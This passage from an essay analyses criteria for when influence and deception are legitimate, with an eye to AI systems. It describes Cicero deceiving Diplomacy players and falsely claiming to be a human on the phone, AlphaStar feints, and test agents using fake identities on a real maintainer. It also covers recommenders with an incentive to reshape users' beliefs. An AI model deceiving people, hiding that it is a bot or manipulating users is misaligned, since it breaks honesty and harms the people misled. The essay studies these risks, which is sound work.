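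Cicero's messages were less closely tied to its plan than they might seem. It recalculated the plan whenever it sent or received a message, so a promise that matched the plan when it was sent might not match it later. The moves it discussed for future turns came from a model that imitated human players, not from the planner.

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) use the game records to dispute Meta's statements that Cicero was trained to be "largely honest and helpful" and would never intentionally backstab. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, told England that it would defend her there, and then reported to Germany that it was ready. It had made the plan with Germany first, so it hadn't simply changed its mind. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected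 Russia to betray it.

Such examples show that Cicero deceived people, but not how often. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran about two dozen games between Cicero and people. They asked the human players to mark deceptive messages, and used software to compare each player's promises with the orders they submitted. A promised move missing from the final orders counted as a broken commitment, even if the player had innocently changed plans and forgotten to mention it. Cicero won nearly every game, yet it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players. So "largely honest" may be fair by the standards of Diplomacy, but "never" is not.

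If agreement excuses bluffs, the person playing England has no complaint about being deceived over the North Sea, because she had joined a game where allies lie. People who read Meta's description of Cicero had not joined a game, so Meta owed them a true description. Park and colleagues' objection is strongest against Meta's claim and weak against the deception in the game.

It is less clear that the rules excuse one of Cicero's lies. After its servers failed for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Diplomacy sets no limits on what players may lie about, so perhaps this was a legitimate move. But common knowledge of the rules includes knowing who is playing, and Meta had entered Cicero anonymously. Players care whether an opponent is a bot. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*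 reports that in an earlier trial, using a version without conversation, players learned that each game included one bot and tried to find and eliminate it. The website did tell its users in general terms that it took part in AI research, but that is weak grounds for saying that these players had agreed to play a machine posing as a human.

A designer could write the exemption as two lists, one of the people who have agreed and one of the kinds of statement their agreement covers. The false-belief ban would then allow a false belief only if its holder was on the first list and the statement that caused it was of a kind on the second. In Kuhn poker the second list is short because players can only bet or pass. Cicero wrote free text, so the monitor would have to judge whether each sentence was about the war or about the writer.

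### Decoys, camouflage and the law of war

Enemies in a war have not agreed to play a game, but the law of war still permits many kinds of deception. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war, which are acts that mislead an adversary or induce him to act recklessly, without breaking any rule of the law of armed conflict. The article's examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation.

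The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that he is entitled to protection under the law of armed conflict, or must give it to someone else, while intending to betray that trust. Examples are pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. A general may build a plywood tank to draw enemy fire, but his soldiers may not raise a white flag and then shoot the men who come to accept their surrender.

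An ambush under a white flag and a plywood tank involve similar amounts of deception and do similar harm to the soldiers deceived. The difference is that soldiers on every side need the white flag to be reliable. If they learn that it may hide an ambush, they will fire on the next group that raises one, even if that group really is surrendering. In Carson's terms, a white flag carries a guarantee that a plywood tank lacks. In this respect, perfidy is like a lawyer inventing a rival buyer, and camouflage is like a lawyer inflating a price limit.

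Sobel discusses a model of feints in which an attacker divides her forces between two fronts and the defender sees only a noisy sign of where they went. The attacker bluffs and deceives, but she does not lie, because her troop movements have no accepted meaning. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's AI for playing the video game StarCraft II, learned the same sort of feint, sending troops to one area as a distraction with no attack planned there.

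Researchers have also automated decoys outside games. Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, consider a convoy carrying an important person to one of several destinations, while an observer waits to send an assassin once he knows which one. They distinguish hiding the real destination, so that the observer can't tell which it is, from showing a false one, so that he picks wrongly.

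Their observer compares how far the convoy is from each place with how far it was at the start, and favours the place to which the distance has fallen most. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, are each 10 km from the start and 12 km from each other, across open ground, and the convoy is going to A. Because the starting distances are equal, the observer favours whichever hospital is nearer. These are the convoy's main choices:

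| Route | Length | What the observer thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to A | 10 km | A, from the first metre |
| To the midpoint between A and B, then to A | 14 km | Can't tell for the first 8 km |
| To B, then back to A | 22 km | B, until 6 km from A |

No route can keep the secret once it comes closer than 6 km to A, because every point that close to A is more than 6 km from B. Masters and Sardina call this distance the radius of maximum probability and give a formula for estimating it safely without probabilities. *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning*, by Price, Pereira and colleagues, extends the approach from routes to plans of any kind.

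A ban on causing false beliefs forbids the trip towards B but allows the middle route, if the designer reads the ban as permitting concealment. Under the ban, the observer has to guess and will send the assassin to the right hospital half the time. On Sobel's definition both detours are deceptive, since the observer would have learned more from the direct road.

Neither the assassin nor the gang hunting the witness has agreed to any rules. If agreement were the only excuse, the witness would have no excuse for laying a false trail when she travels south. Carson's appeal to self-defence fits her case much better, and Article 37 adds a sensible limit, which is that she shouldn't fake a signal that other people's safety depends on. She may buy a train ticket she won't use, but she shouldn't make a false emergency call to draw the gang away.

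Self-defence is a dangerous exemption to write into an AI's objective, though. Other people can give or refuse agreement, but the AI itself would judge who is an enemy. An AI that may deceive its enemies scores higher on its objective by judging more people to be enemies.

### A surprise can't be agreed in advance

The hosts of the surprise party can't ask the guest of honour to agree to it, because asking would spoil it, but they will disclose the deception within seconds of her opening the door. Disclosure limits how long she holds the false belief and gives her a chance to object, which the seller of the fund never intends to give his client. But it comes too late to count as agreement. If disclosure excuses the party, it does so because she is pleased, or would have been, which is a different criterion from agreement.

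The closest she may have come to agreeing beforehand is saying last year that she loves surprises, or throwing one for somebody else. She would then know that her friends sometimes mislead her about dinner, without knowing which dinner. Staff who agree to occasional fake phishing emails as a security exercise are in the same position. This kind of general agreement covers only what she could reasonably have had in mind, so it wouldn't excuse friends who staged a fake kidnapping on the way to the restaurant.

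A woman who has never said anything about surprises hasn't agreed to a surprise party, even in general terms. Most people would still call the party legitimate, because they judge it by how small the lie is and how well her friends know her.

### What developers tell their models

Companies that build chatbots have adopted versions of the agreement criterion. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that by default they should not mislead users. A user can explicitly override this default, for instance by asking for role-play, but a developer who builds a product on the model can't. The person who would hear the falsehoods therefore decides whether to waive honesty, as the agreement criterion requires.

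Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, applies its honesty rules to sincere assertions. Role-play that the user has set up doesn't count as lying, and neither does arguing one side of a question or writing a persuasive essay on request. Even in an agreed role, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Under both sets of rules, a model may bluff a user who has asked for a game of poker.

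Neither exemption clearly extends to third parties. If a user asks a model to bargain with a stranger over a car, the user can waive honesty only for himself. Anthropic says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, which seems to forbid Claude from stating a false price limit, even though a lawyer negotiating for the user may state one. Carson could reply that a false limit is not a sincere assertion, since both sides know not to take such limits literally, but that depends on whether this stranger knows it.

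As AI agents act on their own, they meet more people who never set up a role for them to play. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents being tested had used fake identities on a real software maintainer who had not agreed to any of it.

### What agreement settles

Applied to the eight test cases, as an exception to the false-belief ban, the criterion gives these results:

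| Test case | Has the target agreed? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Poker bluff | Yes, by sitting down to play | Excused |
| Invented return | No | Forbidden |
| False trail | No | Forbidden, though most people would allow it |
| Surprise party | In general terms at most | Unclear |
| Conspiracy feed | Only to the terms of service | Depends on what counts as agreement |
| Bridge warning, arithmetic lesson, trial results | Makes no difference | Allowed, because the beliefs are true |

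The criterion is most useful for telling the poker bluff from the invented return, which the false-belief ban can't do alone. Even a reader who accepts Carr's view of business should reject the seller's defence, because anyone could check a fund's past return, the client believed the invented figure, and he risked savings he had never agreed to stake in a game of bluffing.

Requiring an AI to get people's agreement before influencing them also can't replace the ban. The same requirement would forbid the clearest case of legitimate influence, in which a stranger who has seen the bridge collapse waves down cars. The driver who installed the navigation assistant has arguably agreed to its warnings, but nobody has agreed to the stranger's. Under that requirement, the patient who has refused the drug could also stop his doctor from showing him the trial.

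The user of the conspiracy feed accepted terms of service that probably mentioned personalised recommendations. But he didn't know that the feed gained by changing what he believed, so he hasn't agreed to the rules in the way a poker player has. A monitor can't easily check what a user understood, though it can easily check whether he clicked "accept". If the click were enough, the company could excuse the feed by adding a sentence to its terms.

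## Is influence legitimate when it makes beliefs more accurate?

The stranger who waves down cars before a collapsed bridge has nobody's agreement, but he leaves the drivers with a more accurate picture of the road. This suggests judging influence by its effect on accuracy. The criterion has three versions:

- The truth test: every belief that the influencer causes is true.
- The average test: over all the occasions when the influencer acts, the targets' beliefs become more accurate.
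- The sensitivity test: the influencer would have acted differently if the facts had been different.

### When every belief has to be true

For bluffs, decoys and surprises, the truth test gives the same results as the ban on causing false beliefs, but it has problems when beliefs are probabilities. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, the philosophers Fallis and Lewis point out that a big poker bet can work without convincing the opponent, by raising just enough doubt to make him fold. They count a person as misled if his probabilities end up further from the truth, even if he never believes anything false outright.

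A designer might therefore forbid an AI to raise anyone's probability for anything false. The philosopher Brian Skyrms uses a rule like this to define misleading signals, and Fallis and Lewis object that it is too broad. Suppose a driver knows that one of the bridge, the tunnel and the ferry is closed, and thinks each is equally likely. The bridge is closed, and her assistant tells her that it is either the bridge or the tunnel. Her probability that the bridge is closed rises from one third to one half, but so does her probability for the tunnel, which is open. She is better informed, yet the rule counts the message as misleading. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez finds that Skyrms's theory also classes some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

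The truth test can also be too lenient. *How much can value learning be disentangled*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, observes that anyone explaining a hard subject has to simplify, leave out relevant details and emphasise whatever helps the listener. A clever manipulator does the same, and can do it while saying only true things.

### Scoring a belief

The average test needs a measure of accuracy, and a simple one is the squared error. If a person gives a claim the probability *q*, her error is (1 − *q*)² when the claim is true and *q*² when it is false. Someone who is certain and right scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong scores 1, and someone at 50% scores 0.25 either way.

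If her probabilities are calibrated, a claim she puts at *q* is true a fraction *q* of the time, so her expected squared error is:

*q*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)*q*² = *q*(1 − *q*)

### The prosecutor who tells the truth

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted. The judge wants only the right verdict, and convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she acquits everyone.

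The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run. The law requires him to report the full outcome. If he chose an investigation that always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He gets more convictions with one that gives a "guilty" result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones get a "guilty" result, and the other 40, all innocent, are cleared.

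A judge who sees a "guilty" result knows that half the people with that result are innocent. She puts the probability of guilt at exactly 50%, so she convicts, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions. She knows that he designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could.

Her expected squared error was 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 before the investigation. Afterwards it is 0.25 for the 60 defendants with a "guilty" result and 0 for the other 40, which averages 0.15. The table adds a naive judge, who thinks that a "guilty" result is never wrong:

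| What the judge has to go on | Expected squared error | Convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0.21 | 0% | 70% |
| The prosecutor's investigation, which she understands | 0.15 | 60% | 70% |
| The same investigation, which she takes at face value | 0.30 | 60% | 70% |
| An investigation that reveals everything | 0 | 30% | 100% |

The judge who understands the investigation is better informed than she was, but her verdicts are no more accurate, because she used to acquit 30 guilty people and now convicts 30 innocent ones. The naive judge convicts the same people, yet the prosecutor's influence passes the average test for the first judge and fails it for the naive one.

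A rule requiring honest reporting can't stop the prosecutor, because he already reports everything he finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite Brady v. Maryland, a Supreme Court case that requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence favouring the accused, and he would comply with it. They also show that the outcome stays the same if he may withhold results, provided that the judge can verify what he reports. He hides nothing he knows from the judge, and after a "guilty" result they both think there is a 50% chance of guilt. Kamenica and Gentzkow's other examples include tobacco companies, which commission outside studies of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are.

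The judge can protect herself by being harder to convince. If she convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor's best investigation would wrongly implicate about 3 innocent people per 100 defendants, because implicating more would lose him the convictions. Her expected error would fall to 0.03. If she kept her original threshold and 60% of defendants were guilty, she would convict everyone by default, and the prosecutor would do best not to investigate.

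### Why an audience that understands the speaker always learns something

In the model, the judge's probabilities after the investigation must average to the probability she started with. Here, she has a 60% chance of ending at 50% and a 40% chance of ending at 0%, which averages to 30%. The same holds for anyone who updates correctly and knows how a speaker decides what to say.

The expected squared error *q*(1 − *q*) is highest at 50% and falls towards 0 on either side, in a curve that bends downwards everywhere. Spreading probabilities out around their average therefore lowers the expected error, or leaves it unchanged if the speaker conveys nothing. So when the comparison is with silence, even a selfish speaker can fail the average test only if his audience misjudges him.

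Beliefs can also become more accurate on average when a few people lie. A comment on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, another LessWrong essay, imagines a population split almost evenly between good and evil people. When asked whether they are good, all of them answer honestly except for 2% who are evil and claim to be good. If a stranger says he is good, the probability that he is good rises from 49% to 96%. The expected squared error across all strangers falls from 0.25 to 0.02, yet each liar leaves the person who asked 96% sure that he is good. An AI could likewise make its customers' beliefs more accurate on average by answering most of them honestly, while lying to the 2% who were worth the most money.

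### The same score at the card table

In Kuhn poker, suppose that the first player holds the queen and has checked. Her opponent is equally likely to have the jack or the king, so her error starts at 0.25. At the equilibrium rate of bluffing, he bets two hands in three, and a bet raises her probability for the king to 75%. Her expected error is then 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. In the other third of hands he checks, which tells her that he has the jack, so her error is 0. On average:

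2/3 × 0.1875 + 1/3 × 0 = 0.125

Her opponent's play halves her error. If he never bluffed, a bet would always mean the king and a check the jack, so her error would be 0. If he bet every jack, she would learn nothing and her error would stay at 0.25.

These are averages over all the hands in which she checks a queen. In the hands where he is bluffing, her error rises from 0.25 to about 0.56 (0.75²).

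### Better than silence, or as good as full disclosure?

The prosecutor and the bluffer both leave their targets better informed than silence would, but worse informed than full disclosure would. The average test therefore allows their influence if the baseline is silence, but not if it is full disclosure.

Sobel's definition of deception compares a message with the others that the speaker could have sent, rather than with what the listener believed beforehand. One of his reasons is that, if prior beliefs are the baseline, a speaker may have no way to avoid deceiving. Suppose a house buyer would take either praise of the roof or silence about it as a sign that the roof is sound. If the roof leaks, the buyer ends up further from the truth whether the seller praises it or says nothing.

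A general rule requiring full disclosure would be far too demanding. The witness would have to tell the gang which train she was taking, and a doctor would have to give her patient the reports of every trial of the drug, which the patient couldn't read. Even full disclosure may not prevent steering. *How much can value learning be disentangled* points out that an AI could manipulate people through the order in which it presents the whole truth.

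US consumer law takes a middle position. Sobel describes the Federal Trade Commission's guidelines, under which a practice is deceptive if it misleads a consumer who is acting reasonably, in a way that materially affects the consumer. Omissions can also be deceptive, so a fund seller would have to mention a large exit fee but not the colour of the office carpet. To apply this rule, a monitor has to know what the customer is trying to decide, which the squared error doesn't account for.

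### Knowing more and choosing worse

A comment on *How much can value learning be disentangled* shows why the decision matters, and its point can be put in terms of slot machines. A gambler thinks the left machine pays $1 a play on average and the right one $2. They actually pay $0.50 and about $0.67. Both of her estimates are too high, but she correctly prefers the machine on the right.

Now somebody shows her a long and honest record of the right machine's payouts. She learns that it pays $0.67, still thinks the left one pays $1, and switches to the left. The sum of the squared errors in her two estimates falls from 2.03 to 0.25, so her beliefs about the machines are much more accurate, but she makes 17 cents less per play. The commenter would call this manipulation if somebody did it on purpose.

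The result changes if the score measures her accuracy on the question she has to answer, which is whether the right machine pays more. Under the commenter's assumptions about how unsure she is, her confidence that it does falls from 76% to 37%, and her squared error on that question rises from 0.06 to 0.40.

In theory, free information never makes a person's choices worse on average by her own estimate, since she can always ignore it. This reasoning fails when somebody who knows both machines' records chooses which one to show her. If she knew his motive, she could defend herself, because she would wonder why he had shown her only one.

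Scoring every possibility at once is no safer. In the LessWrong essay that prompted the comment about evil strangers, a firefly enters a part of the forest where it has a one in three chance of finding a mate, a one in six chance of meeting a predator, and otherwise finds nothing. Mates flash a signal, and predators have evolved to copy it. Once the fireflies have adapted, a flash means a mate two times in three and a predator one time in three. Suppose the flash comes from a predator. The squared errors for all three possibilities add up to 1.06 before the flash and 0.89 after it, so the firefly's beliefs are more accurate by this measure, even though the flash leads it to fly towards a predator that will eat it.

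Fallis and Lewis at one point accepted that such a signal is sneaky without being misleading. But in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they offer an account of what signals mean that counts the prey as misled.

Following the slot machine example, a designer could score an AI only on the questions that matter to the person's decision, but somebody has to choose those questions. In *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong discussion that applies the prosecutor's model to persuasive AI, one participant expects that listing the possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. People will also dispute some of the answers. When a reader of the essay on value learning objected that teachers measure understanding perfectly well, the reply was that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. Nobody disputes that 7 × 8 is 56, but a tutor in history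 or biology would need a marking scheme that some parents reject.

### A method that can convince anyone of anything

If an AI could convince anybody of anything in a quiet twenty-minute conversation, without shouting or keeping people awake, each conversation would look harmless. But a listener's conviction would be no evidence for what the AI told him, because he would be just as convinced if it were false.

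Bayes' rule makes this exact. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence changes them like this:

odds after = odds before × P(message | true) / P(message | false)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more often the message appears when the claim is true than when it is false.

| Message | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio |
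|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge warning from an assistant that never gives false alarms | 1 | 0 | Unlimited |
| A bet in Kuhn poker, as a sign of the king | 1 | 1/3 | 3 |
| The prosecutor's "guilty" result | 1 | 3/7 | 7/3 |
| Success by an AI that can convince anyone of anything | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. If the listener's friend thought the claim was 30% likely to be true, and then saw him leave the conversation convinced, she should still think it is 30% likely.

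So the sensitivity test can be a matter of degree. LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* is named after Scott Alexander's term for weapons that are stronger in the hands of the good side than the bad. He argued that logical debate is one, whereas rhetoric and violence work equally well for both sides. He added that debate has this advantage in ideal conditions, which may never occur.

Developers could measure how much more often an AI convinces people of true claims than false ones by randomly assigning it claims to argue for, half of them true and half false. If it succeeded with 80% of the true claims and 75% of the false ones, the ratio would be 1.07. A listener who initially gave a claim a 50% chance of being true would then be justified in raising that only to about 52%, however good the argument sounded.

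An AI able to convince people of falsehoods might never do it. A persuasive tutor could likewise teach only what is true, and her pupils would be right to believe her. But their reason for believing her would have to come from knowing her habits, because a lesson on a false claim would feel the same as a lesson on a true one. People who can't check an AI's habits have only its arguments to judge by.

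As worded, the sensitivity test also has a loophole. An AI that always stated the opposite of the truth would pass, because it would have spoken differently if the facts had been different. Anyone who knew its habit could learn the truth from it, but others would be misled. To close the loophole, the test has to compare how far the target's belief moves with how far the likelihood ratio justifies moving it. The judge who understands the prosecutor goes from 30% to 50%, as a ratio of 7/3 justifies, while the naive judge goes to 100%, which is too far. The repaired test therefore still allows the prosecutor to steer a judge who understands him, which is also a weakness of the average test.

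### The eight cases

The table uses silence as the baseline for the average test and the repaired wording of the sensitivity test.

| Test case | Truth test | Average test | Sensitivity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge warning | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Arithmetic lesson | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Trial results | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on how the doctor chose the trial |
| Poker bluff | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed at the equilibrium rate |
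| False trail | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Surprise party | Forbidden | Forbidden, unless scored afterwards | Forbidden |
| Invented return | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Conspiracy feed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In the arithmetic lesson, it makes no sense to ask what the tutor would have said if 7 × 8 were not 56, because 7 × 8 could not have been anything else. But we can check whether the tutor's method would also support a false answer such as 54, and it would not, because a student who correctly counts seven rows of eight gets 56.

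How strongly the trial results support the drug depends on what the doctor would have done if it were useless. Suppose that one trial in twenty of a useless drug looks favourable by luck. If researchers had run twenty trials, there would be a 64% chance that she would have at least one favourable trial to show her patient. A trial that she picked because it was favourable is therefore weak evidence, even if every figure in it is correct. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the major biomedical journals only consider a randomised trial if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration lets outsiders count the trials that nobody showed them.

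The seller of the fund would have claimed a 12% return whatever it had earned, so his claim has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the fund does that well. If it doesn't, and his client goes from 20% to 90% confident that it does, the client's squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.81. The conspiracy feed fails for the same reason, because it picks videos by the clicks they will bring, which don't depend on whether the videos are true.

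A witness fleeing a gang lays a false trail to the north because she is going south. If the gang knew this, they would search in the south. Accuracy is the wrong standard for judging what she does, because the trail is meant to mislead them.

The surprise party fails the accuracy test while the guest of honour is on her way to the restaurant, because her friends told her to expect a quiet dinner and would have said the same if it were true. By the next morning she knows the truth, and her error is 0. But a designer who scored beliefs only after the truth came out would also excuse a seller who misled a client about a fund, once the client read about its collapse in the newspaper. Late scoring also wouldn't permit deceiving the gang to protect the witness, who is safe only while the gang is still wrong.

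## Is influence legitimate when the person gains from it or would approve?

The gang would have more accurate beliefs if it knew the witness had gone south, but few people think she owes it the truth. Judging influence only by accuracy ignores how beliefs affect the people who hold them and everyone else. The benefit test allows influence if it leaves the target better off than he would have been without it. The approval test allows influence that the target would endorse beforehand, afterwards, or on reflection under ideal conditions.

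### Deception as a loss to the listener

Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Deception in Decision Making*, turn the benefit test into a definition of deception. They don't count false statements, because nobody can tell the whole truth, true statements can mislead, and a false one can lead a listener to act more in line with his own goals. They measure the listener's regret:

regret = reward from acting on his earlier beliefs − reward from acting on his beliefs after the conversation

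If the regret is positive, the speaker has deceived him. If it is negative, they call the speaker altruistic. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, which contradicts their own explanation of it.)

In their example, Sam is selling a house and Luca has to decide whether to view it. Suppose that a viewing takes Luca 1 point of effort and is worth 5 if the house has a garage. He thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, so a viewing is worth 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 to him, and he plans to stay at home. Sam truthfully mentions that the last owner kept two cars. Luca now thinks there is an 80% chance of a garage, so he goes. If there is no garage, he loses 1 point, so his regret is 1 and Sam's remark is deceptive. If there is one, he gains 4, so his regret is −4 and the same true remark is altruistic.

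The reward can also be something other than a practical outcome, such as the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. To see which version fits ordinary judgment, the researchers asked 50 people to rate how deceptive 30 conversations each were, and compared the ratings with the regret. The correlations were:

| Conversation | Practical loss | Loss of accuracy | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| House sale | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
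| Nutrition advice | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

In all three settings, the ratings followed accuracy more closely than practical loss. A combination of the two matched the ratings best, but the researchers fitted it to those ratings by regression, so it was bound to match them at least as well as either measure alone. The study also provides little evidence about legitimacy, because people rated whether a conversation was deceptive, not whether it was wrong.

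Later work by the same group dropped practical loss. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines "deceptive regret" as the total amount by which a listener's beliefs change, in any direction. A true warning that raises a driver's confidence that a bridge has collapsed from 2% to 90% would therefore score 0.88. The researchers acknowledge this flaw and replace the measure with belief misalignment, which measures how much further from the truth the listener ends up. The bridge warning would score −0.88 on that measure. On 60 dialogues rated by 20 people, belief misalignment correlated with the ratings at 0.79 and deceptive regret at 0.74, a small gap for so few dialogues.

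They then trained a model playing a house seller with a penalty for misalignment. Its misalignment averaged 0.11, against 0.49 for a standard instruction-tuned model. It scored 0.40 on the sales task, against 0.53 for the standard model, a drop the researchers don't consider significant. The penalty would stop Sam from misleading Luca about the garage, but it doesn't depend on whether Luca gains from the visit.

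### A bluff that helps the opponent is a mistake

A poker bluff fails the benefit test by construction. Poker only moves chips between players, so whatever the bluffer gains, the opponent loses.

In Kuhn poker, the second player's equilibrium bluffs earn him no more on average than checking would, so they leave the first player no better or worse off. A bluff can't be expected to leave her better off, because a player wouldn't bluff if he expected to lose by it. But his habit of bluffing does leave her worse off, because she would average 1/9 of a chip more per hand if he could never bluff.

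The benefit test also forbids honest play. When he bets a king against her queen, she loses a third of a chip more on average than if he had checked. Any good move harms the opponent, so the test can't distinguish bluffs from honest play.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures a victim's regret in games against a different baseline, the choice of a player who reasons more deeply and sees through the deception. If the first player folds her queen to a jack, she loses 1 chip. A player who saw through the bluff would call and win 2, so her regret is 3. This measures how well the bluff worked, which is useful for studying strategy, but not how wrongful it was.

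Someone who enjoys poker may gain from an evening of it even if she loses money. But that shows only that she benefits from a game that includes bluffing, and the same benefit would excuse any move within the rules. Asking whether she gains therefore adds little to asking whether she agreed to the rules.

The gang also loses when the witness escapes, at least by its own standards. A designer who argued that its members are better off for not having committed a murder would be replacing their idea of benefit with his own, and a conspiracy theorist running a video feed could do that just as easily.

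### Lies that leave someone better off

The benefit test also permits some lies, such as those that make the deceived person safer. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) considers automated cars that display their intentions to other road users. A car that is already going to yield to a human driver can display a false intention so that the driver speeds up and clears the junction sooner. This widens the gap between the two cars, which makes encounters with aggressive drivers safer.

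A false display that benefits drivers at one junction can still do harm at the next. If drivers learn that the displays are sometimes false, they will be more likely to ignore the true ones, much as soldiers would stop trusting white flags if some were used as tricks.

The seller who invents a fund's return can also pass a test of whether the person gains. Suppose a client has $10,000 in a bank account that pays 1% a year, and he moves it to the seller's fund because the seller claims it earns 12%, when it earns 4%. After ten years, the client has $14,802 instead of $11,046, so the lie has made him $3,756. But if he retired early because he expected $31,058, he is $16,256 short. Whether he benefited depends on which effects on his life the designer counts.

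Whether the client gained from the lie also depends on what it is compared with. If the true figure, 4%, would have persuaded him to move his money, the lie gave him nothing that the truth wouldn't have. The benefit test reliably rules out the seller's lie only if it compares the result with that of an honest conversation rather than with silence.

Chance also makes it harder to say whether a person gains from being influenced. Suppose that 6 in 100 patients like the one who refused the drug would have a stroke in the next ten years without it, and 4 would with it. If his doctor's trial results persuade all 100 to take a daily pill, 98 of them get no benefit. The doctor can fairly claim only an expected benefit, judged by what she knew when she spoke. It is up to the patient to decide whether that benefit is worth a daily pill, so a designer might ask him.

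### Asking before and asking afterwards

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how what a person approves of can change. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant must either override her current wishes or break its promise to follow her earlier ones.

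In a second version, the assistant caused the change. It had learned that soothing Alice's worries about her health made her happier than encouraging her to eat well. She is now truly satisfied, but her earlier self would be horrified.

Here is how the eight test cases come out if the designer asks whether the target gains, whether he would approve beforehand, and whether he approves afterwards:

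| Test case | Gains? | Approves beforehand? | Approves afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge warning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arithmetic lesson | Yes | Not if he is sure of 54 | Yes |
| Trial results | On average | Perhaps not | Yes |
| Poker bluff | No | Only as part of the game | Only as part of the game |
| False trail | No | No | No |
| Surprise party | Yes | Asking would spoil it | Usually |
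| Invented return | Depends on the baseline | No | Until he finds out |
| Conspiracy feed | Not by his original standards | No | Yes |

Asking for approval beforehand stops the conspiracy feed, but it also lets people block a correction because of the mistake it would correct. It is also weak against gradual change. Suppose Bob's trust in conspiracy videos is 5 on a scale of 100, and he accepts any recommendation that raises it by 3 points. After 30 recommendations, his trust is 95. Bob approved each one beforehand, but at the start he would have rejected the end result. Steven Byrnes, in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, worries that the same could happen to a society. An AI that wanted some outcome and also wanted to respect social norms could achieve it by shifting the norms a little at a time.

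If we judge influence by whether the person approves afterwards, the feed counts as legitimate, because by then it has made Bob like conspiracies. Brainwashing passes the same test, and the more thorough it is, the more sincerely the victim approves. Byrnes adds that people tend to call an interaction counsel if it seems good and manipulation if it seems bad. If so, a designer may learn from someone's approval only which word he will use, not what was done to him.

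Asking what the person would approve of on ideal reflection avoids both problems. Byrnes describes one version, in which an AI counsels someone if it moves him towards what he would conclude with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking, and manipulates him if it moves him away. This fits the test cases well. On reflection, the patient would want to see the trial and Bob would not want the feed. Even the gang, on reflection, might be glad the witness got away.

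But nobody can observe the conclusions of a person with unlimited time. Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers who defend such standards require the imagined judge to be fully informed, impartial and calm, and that one of them, Roderick Firth, required omniscience. Inferring those conclusions from what people say and do is no easier. Someone who assumed that a novice chess player's moves always serve his goals would conclude that he is trying to lose. Byrnes thinks the proposal is worth considering but has no idea what training would give an AI that motivation.

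### A model in which the AI can change the judge

Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI is in some state and picks an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores the step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state the person could be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and mood. Each function can score every action, including those the AI takes while the person is in a different cognitive state.

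Their main example has an AI that can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores each action like this:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows him conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob never wants the AI to show him conspiracy theories, even if he later becomes a believer. If he does become one, he wants the AI to always show them to him, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, so Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

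Now suppose a recommendation system adds up the scores Bob gives at each moment, as one trained on clicks does. The first conspiracy video scores −100, because natural Bob is watching, and every later one scores 100. Over two steps, converting him totals 0, while leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, converting him totals 100 against 30, and over ten steps 800 against 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for problems with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If a person's average score after the change can be higher than any average he would give without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will change him.

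On this definition, an AI influences someone if their evaluations develop differently from how they would have under the inaction policy, where the AI does nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best under it influences the person.

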